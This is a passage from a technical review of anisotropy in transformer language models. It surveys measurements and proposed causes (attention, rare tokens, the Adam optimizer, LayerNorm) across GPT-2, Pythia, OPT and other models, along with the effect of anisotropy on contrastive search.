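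Reducing 768 dimensions to two also hides most of the angle between vectors. If two outputs project to the same point at distance 1 from the origin, and their remaining components each have length 3 and are orthogonal to each other, they look identical in the plot but have a cosine similarity of 0.1. UMAP does not preserve the origin, so angles measured from any point in a UMAP plot have no meaning.

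If the outputs are scaled to length 1 and the principal component analysis does not subtract the mean, the first component's share of the total squared length is an upper bound on the average cosine similarity. A share of 0.2 for a layer's MLP outputs, for instance, would mean that their average cosine is at most 0.2.

### Spread around the mean

Attention outputs are also less evenly spread than MLP outputs after centring, at least in the middle of GPT-2. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that a set of vectors uses. They subtracted the mean from the activations, computed the singular values σₖ, and divided each by their sum to get proportions pₖ. The effective rank is then

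exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The measure equals 768 when all 768 singular values are equal, and 1 when only one is nonzero. The table shows results for the middle layer of four models. All the text comes from the SlimPajama collection, and the Qwen3-8B sample is its GitHub portion.

| Model | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160m | 434 | 594 | 662 |
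| Qwen3-4B | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

In GPT-2 (width 768), the attention output uses 67 percent of the possible directions by this measure, compared with 92 percent for the MLP output and 85 percent for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues describe low rank in attention outputs as consistent across model families. Their figures support this when attention outputs are compared with MLP outputs, but less consistently when they are compared with the residual stream, which has the lowest effective rank in both Qwen3 rows.

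An effective rank of 656 can be consistent with an IsoScore implying that GPT-2's activations use fewer than two directions, because the two measures weight large directions very differently. For example, if one singular value is 100 and the other 767 are 1, the first component holds 93 percent of the variance. The number of directions used to compute IsoScore is then about 1.2, but the effective rank is 510. Wang and colleagues also excluded activations whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean. In the middle of GPT-2 small, that would remove the first-position tokens, which are the likely cause of the most extreme unevenness.

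They trace the low rank of the attention output partly to the output projection matrix, the learned matrix that maps the combined results of the heads back into the stream. If Z contains the heads' results and W is that matrix, the variance of the output along a direction ê is

Var(Z v̂) ‖v‖², where v = W ê and v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The variance of the attention output in each direction depends on how much variance the heads supply and how much the output matrix enlarges or shrinks it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest directions of the attention output were weak mainly because of the matrix. Different heads also write into overlapping directions, which reduces the total number of distinct directions in the output.

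The same matrix can change the average cosine. In the averaging example, it would raise the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8 if it doubled the shared mean and left the variation unchanged. The effective ranks don't reflect this change because they are calculated after centring, which removes the shared mean. Jorgensen's curves and the effective ranks are therefore independent reasons to call GPT-2's attention outputs more anisotropic than its MLP outputs.

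*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports measurements of the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer the paper terms the bottleneck, attention raised the stream's effective rank by 5.4 percent on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 percent. Both models showed this pattern on all three datasets. Attention could make the stream more even by adding variation in directions where the stream has little, even if its output uses fewer directions than the MLP's. GPT-2 might behave differently, so these results don't show which of its components makes the stream less even.

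### A measurement that would separate the components

No one has published a table of average cosines for attention and MLP outputs in the GPT-2 family. The curves show the general pattern, but a reader cannot use them to calculate how much each component contributes to the stream's mean.

The measurement takes little compute because the four models have only 240 attention and MLP outputs, and each requires just two running sums, one of its vectors and one of the same vectors scaled to length 1. The first sum gives the component's mean, and so its share of the stream's common mean vector. The second gives the mean unit vector, and from that the average cosine similarity. The sample should include many separate texts and leave out position 0, and the stream should be recorded on the same tokens.

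The mean embedding and the mean attention and MLP outputs must add up to the residual stream's mean before the final LayerNorm, which would provide a check on the results. Comparing each attention layer's mean output with its constant bias would show how much of that mean comes from the bias and how much from the value vectors. In GPT-2 small, these measurements would also show whether attention or the MLP produces the large means that the first and last blocks add.

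## Differences between GPT-2 small, medium, large and XL

At the last layer, GPT-2 small and medium are strongly anisotropic, while GPT-2 large and XL are much less so. Su and Collier measured all four models in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022, revised 2023), using text from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia in 108 languages. To calculate their isotropy score, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of different tokens in each text, averaged the results over all texts, and subtracted that average from one.

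| Model | Isotropy score | Average cosine similarity | Angle | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.10 | 0.90 | 26° | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.25 | 0.75 | 41° | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.70 | 0.30 | 73° | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.72 | 0.28 | 74° | 1.6 |

The last column uses the earlier formula, average cosine = 1/(1 + r²). The typical deviation from the common vector is a third as long as that vector in GPT-2 small and one and a half times as long in GPT-2 large.

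The average cosine falls by 0.15 from small to medium, by 0.45 from medium to large, and by only 0.02 from large to XL. The parameter count nearly triples from small to medium and roughly doubles at each later step, so a gradual effect of size would be unlikely to produce such a sharp drop between medium and large.

XL's average cosine of 0.28 is well above zero, although Su and Collier call the two larger models isotropic. In XL's 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.025. Word2Vec's average is 0.130, less than half of XL's. Su and Collier describe isotropy scores of 0.25 or lower as clearly anisotropic, and none of the models they tested scores between 0.25 and 0.50. That gap is a good reason to divide the models into two groups, but not to call the upper group isotropic. The lowest score in the upper group, 0.53, corresponds to an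 average cosine of 0.47, about the level that Timkey and van Schijndel found in the middle layers of GPT-2 small.

Some of the remaining similarity in large and XL may come from pairing tokens within the same text. This hardly matters in GPT-2 small, where Timkey and van Schijndel found a similarity of 0.885 between random pairs at the last layer, close to the 0.90 within single texts. The effect could be larger in large and XL, so their averages across different texts could be well below 0.30 and 0.28.

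First-position tokens probably don't cause the break. In a text of ten tokens, a fifth of the pairs include the first token. If its activation in GPT-2 large were at right angles to the others, an average cosine of 0.30 over all pairs would still mean an average of only 0.30/0.8, or about 0.38, among the other nine tokens.

### Other models of the same size

Small models from other families do not have GPT-2 small's anisotropy at the last layer. Su and Collier tested 38 models in 16 languages, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT. The table lists isotropy scores from the smallest model to the largest.

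| Family | Parameters | Isotropy scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 0.10, 0.25, 0.70, 0.72 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million to 2.7 billion | 0.68, 0.55, 0.60 |
| OPT | 125 million to 30 billion | 0.75, 0.69, 0.75, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.68 |
| Russian GPT-2 models | 117 million to 774 million | 0.67, 0.72, 0.77 |
| Indonesian GPT-2 models | 117 million to 774 million | 0.66, 0.67, 0.81 |

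GPT-2 small has an average cosine of 0.90, while GPT-Neo-125M and OPT-125M, which have almost the same number of parameters, have averages of 0.32 and 0.25. Larger models in these two families do not score higher. The smallest of the three GPT-Neo models has the highest average cosine, and the OPT model with 13 billion parameters has the lowest in its family. Scores rise with size in the Russian and Indonesian series, but they start at about 0.67 instead of 0.10.

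GPT-Neo and OPT differ from GPT-2 in training data and design details, so comparing them with GPT-2 does not isolate the effect of size. The models for other languages are more comparable because they follow GPT-2's design. Fifteen of them, one for each language other than English, are the size of GPT-2 small, and their scores range from 0.53 for Arabic to 0.83 for German. A GPT-2 model of that size is therefore not necessarily strongly anisotropic at its last layer.

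Su and Collier conclude that the anisotropy problem exists only in two English models. They list training data, initialisation and optimisation as possible causes, but leave investigating them to later work. Their conclusion holds for last-layer scores among the models they tested. Size could still matter in combination with something particular to OpenAI's training, since OpenAI produced both the anisotropic models and the less anisotropic ones.

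### What further training does to the two smaller models

Some of the highest-scoring models in other languages are versions of OpenAI's English GPT-2 small that were trained further on text in those languages. Pierre Guillou made the Portuguese one this way, using a little over one gigabyte of Portuguese Wikipedia. According to Hugging Face's *GPorTuguese-2* page, five passes through the text took about 30 hours on one GPU. Hugging Face's *GPT2-small-spanish* page describes the same procedure for Spanish, with about three gigabytes of text and 70 hours on four GPUs.

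The Dutch models also started from OpenAI's English GPT-2. ML6 engineer Thomas Dehaene told the Dutch trade publication Computable that the company fine-tuned it on the Dutch part of OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text. The tags on ML6's *gpt2-small-dutch-finetune-oscar* (2020) and *Dutch finetuned GPT2* list GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium as the respective starting points.

ML6 documented its German models less fully. The page for the small one, ML6's *German finetuned GPT2*, contains little more than that title and the tags "adaption", "recycled" and "gpt2-small". The medium model has the same title and the tags "recycled" and "gpt2-medium". The German models very probably come from the English ones too, but the evidence is weaker than for the Dutch, Portuguese and Spanish models.

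| Starting model | Average cosine in the English model | Average cosine after training on another language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.90 | Portuguese 0.23, Spanish 0.23, Dutch 0.20, German 0.17 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.75 | Dutch 0.21, German 0.19 |

All six descendants have a lower average than GPT-2 large or XL, so the anisotropy of the two smaller models is not a permanent result of their size or design. In the Portuguese case, about a day of extra training removed most of it.

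It is unclear from these models which part of the retraining reduced the anisotropy. The language of the test text changed along with the model, and the vocabulary probably did too. Before any Portuguese training, the model's loss on Portuguese text was 9.95, only slightly better than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens. That suggests that most of the token embeddings no longer matched their tokens and that the model had to relearn them. New token embeddings could have reduced the anisotropy even if further training on English would not have.

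To distinguish between these possibilities, one could continue training GPT-2 small on English with its original vocabulary and measure whether the last layer's average cosine falls as well. Dial did this training in the experiment on position 0 but reported no average cosines.

### Where in the network the models differ

Strong anisotropy in the earlier layers can disappear by the last one. Su and Collier also plotted isotropy scores for the intermediate layers of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models. In these layers, GPT-Neo models generally scored lower than GPT-2 models, although GPT-Neo-125M scored far higher than GPT-2 small at the output. Smaller OPT models were more isotropic than larger ones in the intermediate layers, but their last-layer scores differed little. Su and Collier do not discuss whether the four GPT-2 models differ in isotropy before the last layer.

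Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the average cosine at every layer of the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma families on a sample of The Pile, a large collection of English text. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent in models of every size. The models split into two groups only at the last layer, one nearly isotropic and the other highly anisotropic. If the GPT-2 family follows this pattern, large and XL lose most of their anisotropy near the output, while small and medium keep it.

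More recent measurements on OPT show that a last-layer score can be misleading. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested models from five families, including OPT, and reports average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in all of them. In some layers of OPT and the newer Qwen3 models, the average was at least 0.99. The average typically rose quickly after the input, stayed high through most of the network, and dropped sharply in the last two layers. OPT therefore appears isotropic in Su and Collier's comparison only because they scored it after that drop.

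The evidence for a similar drop in GPT-2 large and XL is mixed. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* reports that the average similarity in the residual stream increases over the final few layers in all four GPT-2 models, which seems to conflict with the low last-layer averages that Su and Collier found in large and XL. However, the two results may come from different activations. Su and Collier used Hugging Face's models, so their values probably come after the final LayerNorm, whereas the residual stream is normally recorded before it. The final LayerNorm could then reduce the similarity in the two larger models and leave it high in the two smaller ones. Recording activations before and after the final LayerNorm on the same text would test this.

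The models also differ near the input. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* reports that activations in GPT-2 large and XL have little similarity at first and grow more similar over the first few layers. In GPT-2 small, the average similarity is already 0.484 at layer 0, partly because of its token embeddings. GPT-2 medium's embeddings also resemble one another. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives an average cosine of 0.309 between them, with half of all pairs between 0.278 and 0.337. For GPT-2 small, the earlier calculation gave a lower limit of about 0.27.

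The low starting values in large and XL suggest that the token embeddings within each of these models are less similar to one another, although position embeddings also contribute to layer 0. Because GPT-2 reuses the token embeddings at the output, the differences at the two ends of the network could be related. An easy first test would be to compute the average cosine similarity of the embeddings in all four models, which requires no text.

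No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the average cosine similarity between activations in all four GPT-2 models. The older results still apply because the weights have not changed, but the disagreement over the last few layers is still unresolved.

### Larger weights in small and medium

The four models divide in the same way by weight size, with GPT-2 small and medium having substantially larger weights than large and XL. Conjecture showed this in its 2023 post on language model internals by plotting the norms of the models' weight matrices, a measure of their overall size, against depth.

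The plots also show different patterns for matrices that write to the residual stream and those that read from it. The norms of the writing matrices, which produce the attention and MLP outputs, increase with depth, but much more in small and medium than in large and XL. The norms of the reading matrices, which include the query and key projections and the first matrix of each MLP, either stay about the same or start very large and quickly drop.

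Conjecture does not specify which norm it used. The most common choice, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, tends to be larger for larger matrices. XL is about twice as wide as small, so a square matrix in XL would have about twice the norm of the corresponding matrix in small if their entries had the same typical size. If Conjecture used this norm, the typical weight in large and XL must be even smaller than it appears in the plots.

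Large writing weights late in the network could contribute to anisotropy by making the last outputs long compared with the rest of the stream. In GPT-2 small, the last block's mean output is long in this way. But larger weights alone do not make activations more similar. Ignoring the bias, doubling a writing matrix doubles both the shared and the varying part of its output, so the cosine between two outputs stays the same.

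Larger writing weights can raise or lower the average cosine similarity in the stream, depending on how much of a block's output is shared across tokens. For example, if the stream has a shared part of length 1 and independent variation of typical length 1, the average cosine is 0.5. Adding an output with a shared part of length 2 in the same direction and independent variation of length 1 raises the average to 9/11, or 0.82. With writing weights twice as large, it rises to 25/30, or 0.83. If the output has no shared part, adding it lowers the average to 1/3, and doubling the weights lowers it further, to 1/6.

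Conjecture's finding is a correlation across only four models. An unrelated property that ranked the models at random would still place small and medium together at one end a third of the time, and any property that steadily rises or falls with size would always do so. Rescaling the writing matrices in the late layers of one model and measuring the last layer again would be a stronger test, as would comparing weight norms in GPT-2 small with those in its Portuguese and Spanish descendants.

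### Contrastive search

The difference between the models has a practical effect on contrastive search, a method of generating text that tries to avoid repetition. At each step, it takes the k most probable next tokens and gives each candidate v the score

(1 − α) p(v) − α maxⱼ cos(hᵥ, hⱼ)

Here p(v) is the candidate's probability, hᵥ is its last-layer activation, and hⱼ is the activation of an earlier token. The second term penalises candidates that closely resemble an earlier token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is zero, the method is greedy search, which always chooses the most probable token.

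A large common vector makes these penalties nearly equal. Suppose two activations have the same length and their deviations from the common vector are at right angles to it. If A is the average cosine similarity and c is the cosine between the two deviations, then

cos = A + (1 − A) c

The common vector multiplies every difference in c by 1 − A, which is Su and Collier's isotropy score. If c is 0.4 higher for one candidate than for another, their penalties differ by 0.04 in GPT-2 small and by 0.29 in XL.

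For example, if α is 0.6 and the two most probable candidates have probabilities of 50 and 20 percent, the first term is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, lower for the less probable candidate. Contrastive search therefore chooses that candidate only if its penalty is more than 0.2 lower. This requires a difference in c of about 0.28 in XL, 0.8 in GPT-2 medium and 2 in GPT-2 small. Since c ranges from −1 to 1, a difference of 2 is its entire range, so contrastive search in GPT-2 small would choose the more probable token in almost every such case.

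Su and Collier's measurements agree with this calculation. They gave each GPT-2 model 40-token opening passages from WebText, GPT-2's training data, and had it generate up to 200 more tokens with k at 5 and α at 0.6. At each step, they computed the spread of the penalties among the five candidates. They call this a variance, though their formula is for a standard deviation. The spread stayed close to zero in small and medium and was notably higher in large and XL. They conclude that contrastive search in the two smaller models degenerates into greedy search.

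The spread of the penalties also increased with the isotropy score across GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Some of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined, since both are computed from cosines between last-layer activations. If nearly all cosines are close to 1, the penalties can differ only slightly.

Falling back to greedy search makes the generated text much more repetitive and much less like human text. In GPT-2 large, greedy search scored 5.38 percent on a diversity measure that penalises repeated phrases, while contrastive search scored 92.54 percent. On MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, greedy search scored 7.91 percent and contrastive search scored 87.26 percent.

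Before these measurements, Su and other colleagues had assumed that all such models needed extra training to separate their token activations, and had developed a training method called SimCTG to do this. GPT-2 large turned out not to need it. Su and Collier fine-tuned one copy on Wikipedia articles in the ordinary way and another with SimCTG, then generated text from both with contrastive search. Human raters preferred the ordinary version in 28.2 percent of comparisons and the SimCTG version in 26.9 percent, and had no preference in the rest. Su and Collier still consider SimCTG essential for GPT-2 small.

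Training on another language seems to have similarly benefited models derived from GPT-2 small and medium. Su and Collier used contrastive search to generate text with the small Portuguese and Spanish models and the medium German and Dutch ones. They asked raters to compare this text with text from nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Raters preferred contrastive search in 75.8% of comparisons for Portuguese, 71.2% for Spanish, 76.8% for German and 85.6% for Dutch.

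## Explanations of where the anisotropy comes from

Researchers have traced anisotropy to rare words, to attention, to how a particular model was trained, and to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. These explanations often address different phenomena. For example, an explanation may account for the similarity of GPT-2's token embeddings but not of its activations, or for the outlier coordinates but not the average cosine similarity.

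### Rare tokens

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, observed that training pushes most word embeddings into a narrow cone when the model uses the same embeddings at its input and output, as GPT-2 does. The mechanism begins at the output. GPT-2 gives token i the score eᵢ · h, where eᵢ is the token's embedding and h is the last-layer activation. After each prediction, plain gradient descent changes the embedding by

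η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

Here η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the predicted probability, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The correct token's embedding moves towards h, and the others move away. The embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text always moves away. If the activations share a direction, the embeddings of rare and unused tokens drift together in the opposite direction. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu named this the "common enemy effect" in 2021.

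Gao and colleagues proved that the best embedding for an unused token has a negative dot product with every activation. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, explain why the final LayerNorm almost guarantees that such a direction exists. LayerNorm's output is hᵢ = gᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, where the normalised values zᵢ add up to zero. Dividing by the gain gᵢ and summing over the coordinates gives

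Σ hᵢ/gᵢ = Σ bᵢ/gᵢ

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so unless it is zero, all activations lie on one side of a plane through the origin.

However, anisotropy can be very weak even when that condition holds. If every gain is 1, every bias is β, and the normalised values are evenly spread, the average cosine similarity is β²/(1 + β²). This is 0.01 when β is 0.1, but 0.9 when β is 3.

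The updates to the embeddings also cancel over the vocabulary, because the values of yᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Suppose there are five tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. The correct token's embedding moves by 0.4ηh and the other four move by −0.1ηh each, so the mean does not change. Under plain gradient descent, the output layer never shifts the mean embedding, however rare some tokens are.

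Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, breaks this balance. It divides each parameter's update by a running root-mean-square of that parameter's past gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the running mean square is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. The embedding of a token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times as large for the same gradient. If the division made all five steps in the example equally long, one embedding would move towards h and four away from it, so the mean would shift three fifths of a step away from h.

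To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with GPT-2's architecture on OpenWebText, once with ordinary Adam and once with Coupled Adam, a variant that divides the updates of all token embeddings by the same vocabulary-wide average. The table shows the length of the mean embedding relative to the average embedding length.

| Model | Adam, 5 billion tokens | Adam, 10 billion | Adam, 20 billion | Coupled Adam, 20 billion |
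|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 355 million | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 760 million | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Coupled Adam removes nearly all of the shift and, at 20 billion tokens, slightly lowers test loss at every model size. The shift is therefore a side effect of the optimizer and does not help the model predict text. With ordinary Adam, the shift keeps growing as training continues.

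If the embeddings have similar lengths, the square of this ratio approximates their average cosine similarity. At 20 billion tokens, this gives 0.67, 0.67 and 0.53 for the three models. The measured average for OpenAI's GPT-2 medium is 0.309, so its embeddings have drifted much less than those of the retrained model of the same size.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) extends the result to other optimizers. Methods whose update is a linear combination of past gradients keep the mean output embedding fixed, as do the newer optimizers Shampoo and Muon, but Adam, Adafactor and Lion do not. The paper also shows that the shift has no effect on predictions if the output embeddings are separate from the input embeddings and training uses no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), because adding the same vector u to every embedding adds the same number, u ·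 h, to every score.

GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so the shifted vectors also enter the network at layer 0. The rare-token account explains the similarity there well. EleutherAI's Pythia models provide a check because their input and output embeddings are separate. Machina and Mercer found that the input embeddings were nearly isotropic in all the Pythia models, including the two smallest, whose output embeddings were strongly anisotropic.

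The account explains less about later layers, since the embeddings in GPT-2 small supply less than 1 percent of the common mean vector at the end of the network. Training may also produce a shared component there because it helps lower the scores of rare tokens. GPT-2 has no separate output bias for each token, but if all last-layer activations contain the same vector m, then m adds eᵢ · m to token i's score in every context, where eᵢ is the token's embedding. This works as a bias, and rare tokens whose embeddings point away from m receive a lower score in every context. One could test this by computing eᵢ · m for every token and comparing it with the log of the token's frequency.

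### Character, speech and image models

If rare words were the only cause, models without a large vocabulary should be much less anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), tested this on models that read characters or bytes. They ran the models on text from WikiText-103 and averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of activations at each layer. Every model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that both read and predicted characters or bytes, such as CANINE-c and ByT5, appeared to have higher averages than the rest.

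The same measurement gave less uniform results on other kinds of data. All layers of the speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) were anisotropic. Most of the image Transformers were anisotropic in at least some layers, but MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had a low average throughout. Most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention as Transformers do, were isotropic, though ResNet-50 was an exception. Rare words therefore cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, but MiT and ViT show that a Transformer can avoid strong anisotropy.

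Godey and colleagues then tested a single untrained Transformer block with weights initialised as in BERT. They gave it 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, with the same vector added to every embedding. They varied the length of this vector, and at every length the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. This fits the earlier calculation, in which averaging preserves a shared component and reduces the rest.

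A longer shared vector also made attention sharper, with more weight on fewer tokens. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the mean query and mean key moved along similar or opposite directions as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention, and that this makes the activations anisotropic. They acknowledge that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

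The algebra supports only part of this suggestion. Write each query as the mean query plus a deviation, qᵢ = q̄ + δqᵢ, and each key as kⱼ = k̄ + δkⱼ. The attention score is then

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + δqᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · δkⱼ + δqᵢ · δkⱼ

The first two terms are the same for every key that token i can attend to, so they don't affect the attention weights, and a direction shared only by the keys therefore cannot sharpen attention. The term q̄ · δkⱼ favours the same keys for every query, so a direction shared by the queries can sharpen attention. GPT-2 small's attention sink is an example, since the query biases that help create it are the same for every token.

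In another test, Godey and colleagues found that layers with a longer mean activation also had a higher average cosine in most language models that use subword tokens, but GPT-2 showed no reliable relation. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between Adler and colleagues' centroid lengths and Timkey and van Schijndel's average cosines is only about 0.03. The relation may be missing in GPT-2 because the common mean vector lengthens at every layer, but from layer 1 to layer 8 the variation between tokens grows at least as fast, so the average cosine falls.

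### Trained and random weights

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 compared GPT-2 large with its trained weights to the same model with random weights whose norms matched the trained ones. The texts included English and French prose, Python code and mathematical notation, and ranged from about 23 to 512 tokens.

In the random model, most pairs of tokens from the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by about layer 5. In the trained model, token activations moved apart through most of the network and came closer again only near the end. The experiment's author concluded that the architecture makes token activations more similar and that training counteracts this effect.

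Attention explains much of the contrast. The random model spread its attention much more evenly than the trained one, so tokens in the same text received similar averages of that text, but a different text would produce a different average. The cosines above 0.9 come from pairs within one text. Unlike the averages measured by Ethayarajh and by Timkey and van Schijndel, they do not establish that a random GPT-2 has a direction common to all texts. The random model also differs from GPT-2 at the start of training because its weights are already as large as the trained ones.

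The experiment also found an effective rank of around 250 for trained models of every size, although their widths range from 768 to 1,600. This similarity is unlikely to be a universal property of the models. A text of n tokens has only n activations at each layer, so its effective rank cannot exceed n. The eight ordinary texts average about 400 tokens, which limits their average effective rank to about 400. One of them has only 23 tokens, and the control text of repeated full stops lowers the average further. With a much larger sample, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 656 in the middle of GPT-2. Repeating the experiment with several thousand activations per layer, pooled over many texts, would show whether the models use the same number of directions.

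### Whether anisotropy is inherent

The measurements in two of the main papers on this question are mostly consistent, although the papers' titles contradict each other. Both papers use the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. Godey and colleagues call a model anisotropic if this average is high in at least one layer. Machina and Mercer base their claim on the last layer, after the final LayerNorm, and on the output embeddings.

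By these standards, the large Pythia models support both papers. At the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine similarity is 0.14, lower than in any GPT-2 model. The average is high in the middle layers and drops sharply in the last block and the final LayerNorm. Pythia-1.4B follows the same pattern. Pythia-410M is a better challenge to Godey and colleagues, since Machina and Mercer describe it as having relatively low similarity in most of its layers. In the two smallest models they measured, with 70 and 160 million parameters, similarity is low in the middle layers and rises sharply at the end.

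Machina and Mercer measured isotropy at 21 evenly spaced training checkpoints and found that it did not decline steadily, as it should have if rare tokens gradually pushed the embeddings into a cone. In Pythia-70M, the output embeddings became less isotropic at the very beginning of training and then more isotropic for a while. From about a third of the way through until the end, they became strongly anisotropic. In Pythia-410M, the average cosine at the last layer fell for the first two thirds of training, rose, and then fell again.

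They suggest that the late decline in Pythia-70M's isotropy reinforces itself. When activations in a batch point in different directions, they push the embeddings of incorrect tokens in different directions, and the pushes partly cancel. Once the activations share a direction, the pushes add up. The initial trigger is unknown. Pythia-70M's accuracy on other tasks fell as its isotropy declined, while the smaller fluctuations in the isotropy of the 410M and 6.9B models had no consistent relation to accuracy.

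Machina and Mercer also compared the learned gain g and bias b of the final LayerNorm. The isotropic Pythia models had short bias vectors, both in absolute terms and relative to the gain, and the anisotropic ones did not. If the normalised values are evenly spread, the earlier formula for equal gains and biases generalises to an average cosine of about

‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + ‖g‖²)

A short bias therefore keeps the average low. Machina and Mercer conclude that the large models optimise the final LayerNorm for isotropy. This conclusion is too strong, because training minimises only the prediction error, and the short bias could have another cause.

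The bias is unlikely to be the main cause in GPT-2 small. To produce an average similarity of 0.9 by itself, it would have to be three times as long as the gain vector, and Adler and colleagues' figures suggest that the activations are already very similar before the final LayerNorm. In large and XL, the final LayerNorm might lower the similarity. The formula requires only the learned gain and bias vectors, so anyone could check how much the bias contributes in all four models.

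Machina and Mercer suspect that separate input and output embeddings make large models more isotropic, but they did not train matched models to test this. Evidence from other models is mixed. The two smallest Pythia models have separate embeddings and are strongly anisotropic, while the OPT models use the same embeddings for input and output yet have low averages at the last layer.

### Adam and the outlier coordinates

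Adam may also explain why so few coordinates produce most of the similarity in GPT-2. In most Transformer computations, no coordinate is special. One could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's predictions. So a shared vector would normally be spread over all the coordinates instead of concentrated in three.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the source of this concentration in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6 in magnitude. As a more general measure, the paper used kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme.

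LayerNorm was one suspected cause of the outliers, because it learns a separate gain for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single gain for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. They also tested whether rounding errors were the cause by rotating a trained model, which hardly changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the attention and MLP layers. When all layers used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers do their calculations. When every read and write used a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Many layers therefore have to work in the same coordinates for large outliers to develop. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, which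 scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. They did not test this by training a model with another optimizer.

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters with their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients randomly, applies Adam's scaling, and then rotates the update back. Most of the models also used a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1, which removes the attention sink.

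| Optimizer | Normalisation gain | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | Single | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
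| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

With a single gain and the modified softmax, changing the optimizer is enough to remove the outliers, though the gradient descent models trained for eight times as long as the others. The outliers return with an ordinary LayerNorm, which has a separate gain for each coordinate, even under OrthoAdam. These results are compatible with Elhage and colleagues' result if Adam and the separate gains can each produce outliers without the other. The ordinary softmax mainly brings back the extreme values at the first token. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at the others. GPT-2 has both the ordinary softmax and separate gains, so Adam is probably only part of the reason for its outliers.

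None of this explains the average cosine, because rotation leaves every cosine unchanged. An optimizer that spread a shared vector over all the coordinates instead of one would remove the outlier without reducing the anisotropy. Kaul and colleagues report kurtosis and maximum values but no cosines, so their results do not show whether OrthoAdam also makes the activations less similar to one another.

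### Learning dynamics

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (ICML 2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues propose a cause that does not depend on one component. They assume that, near any word, activations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. At a small distance t from the centre, the part of an activation that lies along the surface has a length of about t, while the part that leaves the surface because of its curvature has a length proportional to t². The gradient of a linear layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so updates along the surface are larger, and the ratio between the two grows as t shrinks. Training therefore strengthens the directions in which the activations already vary.

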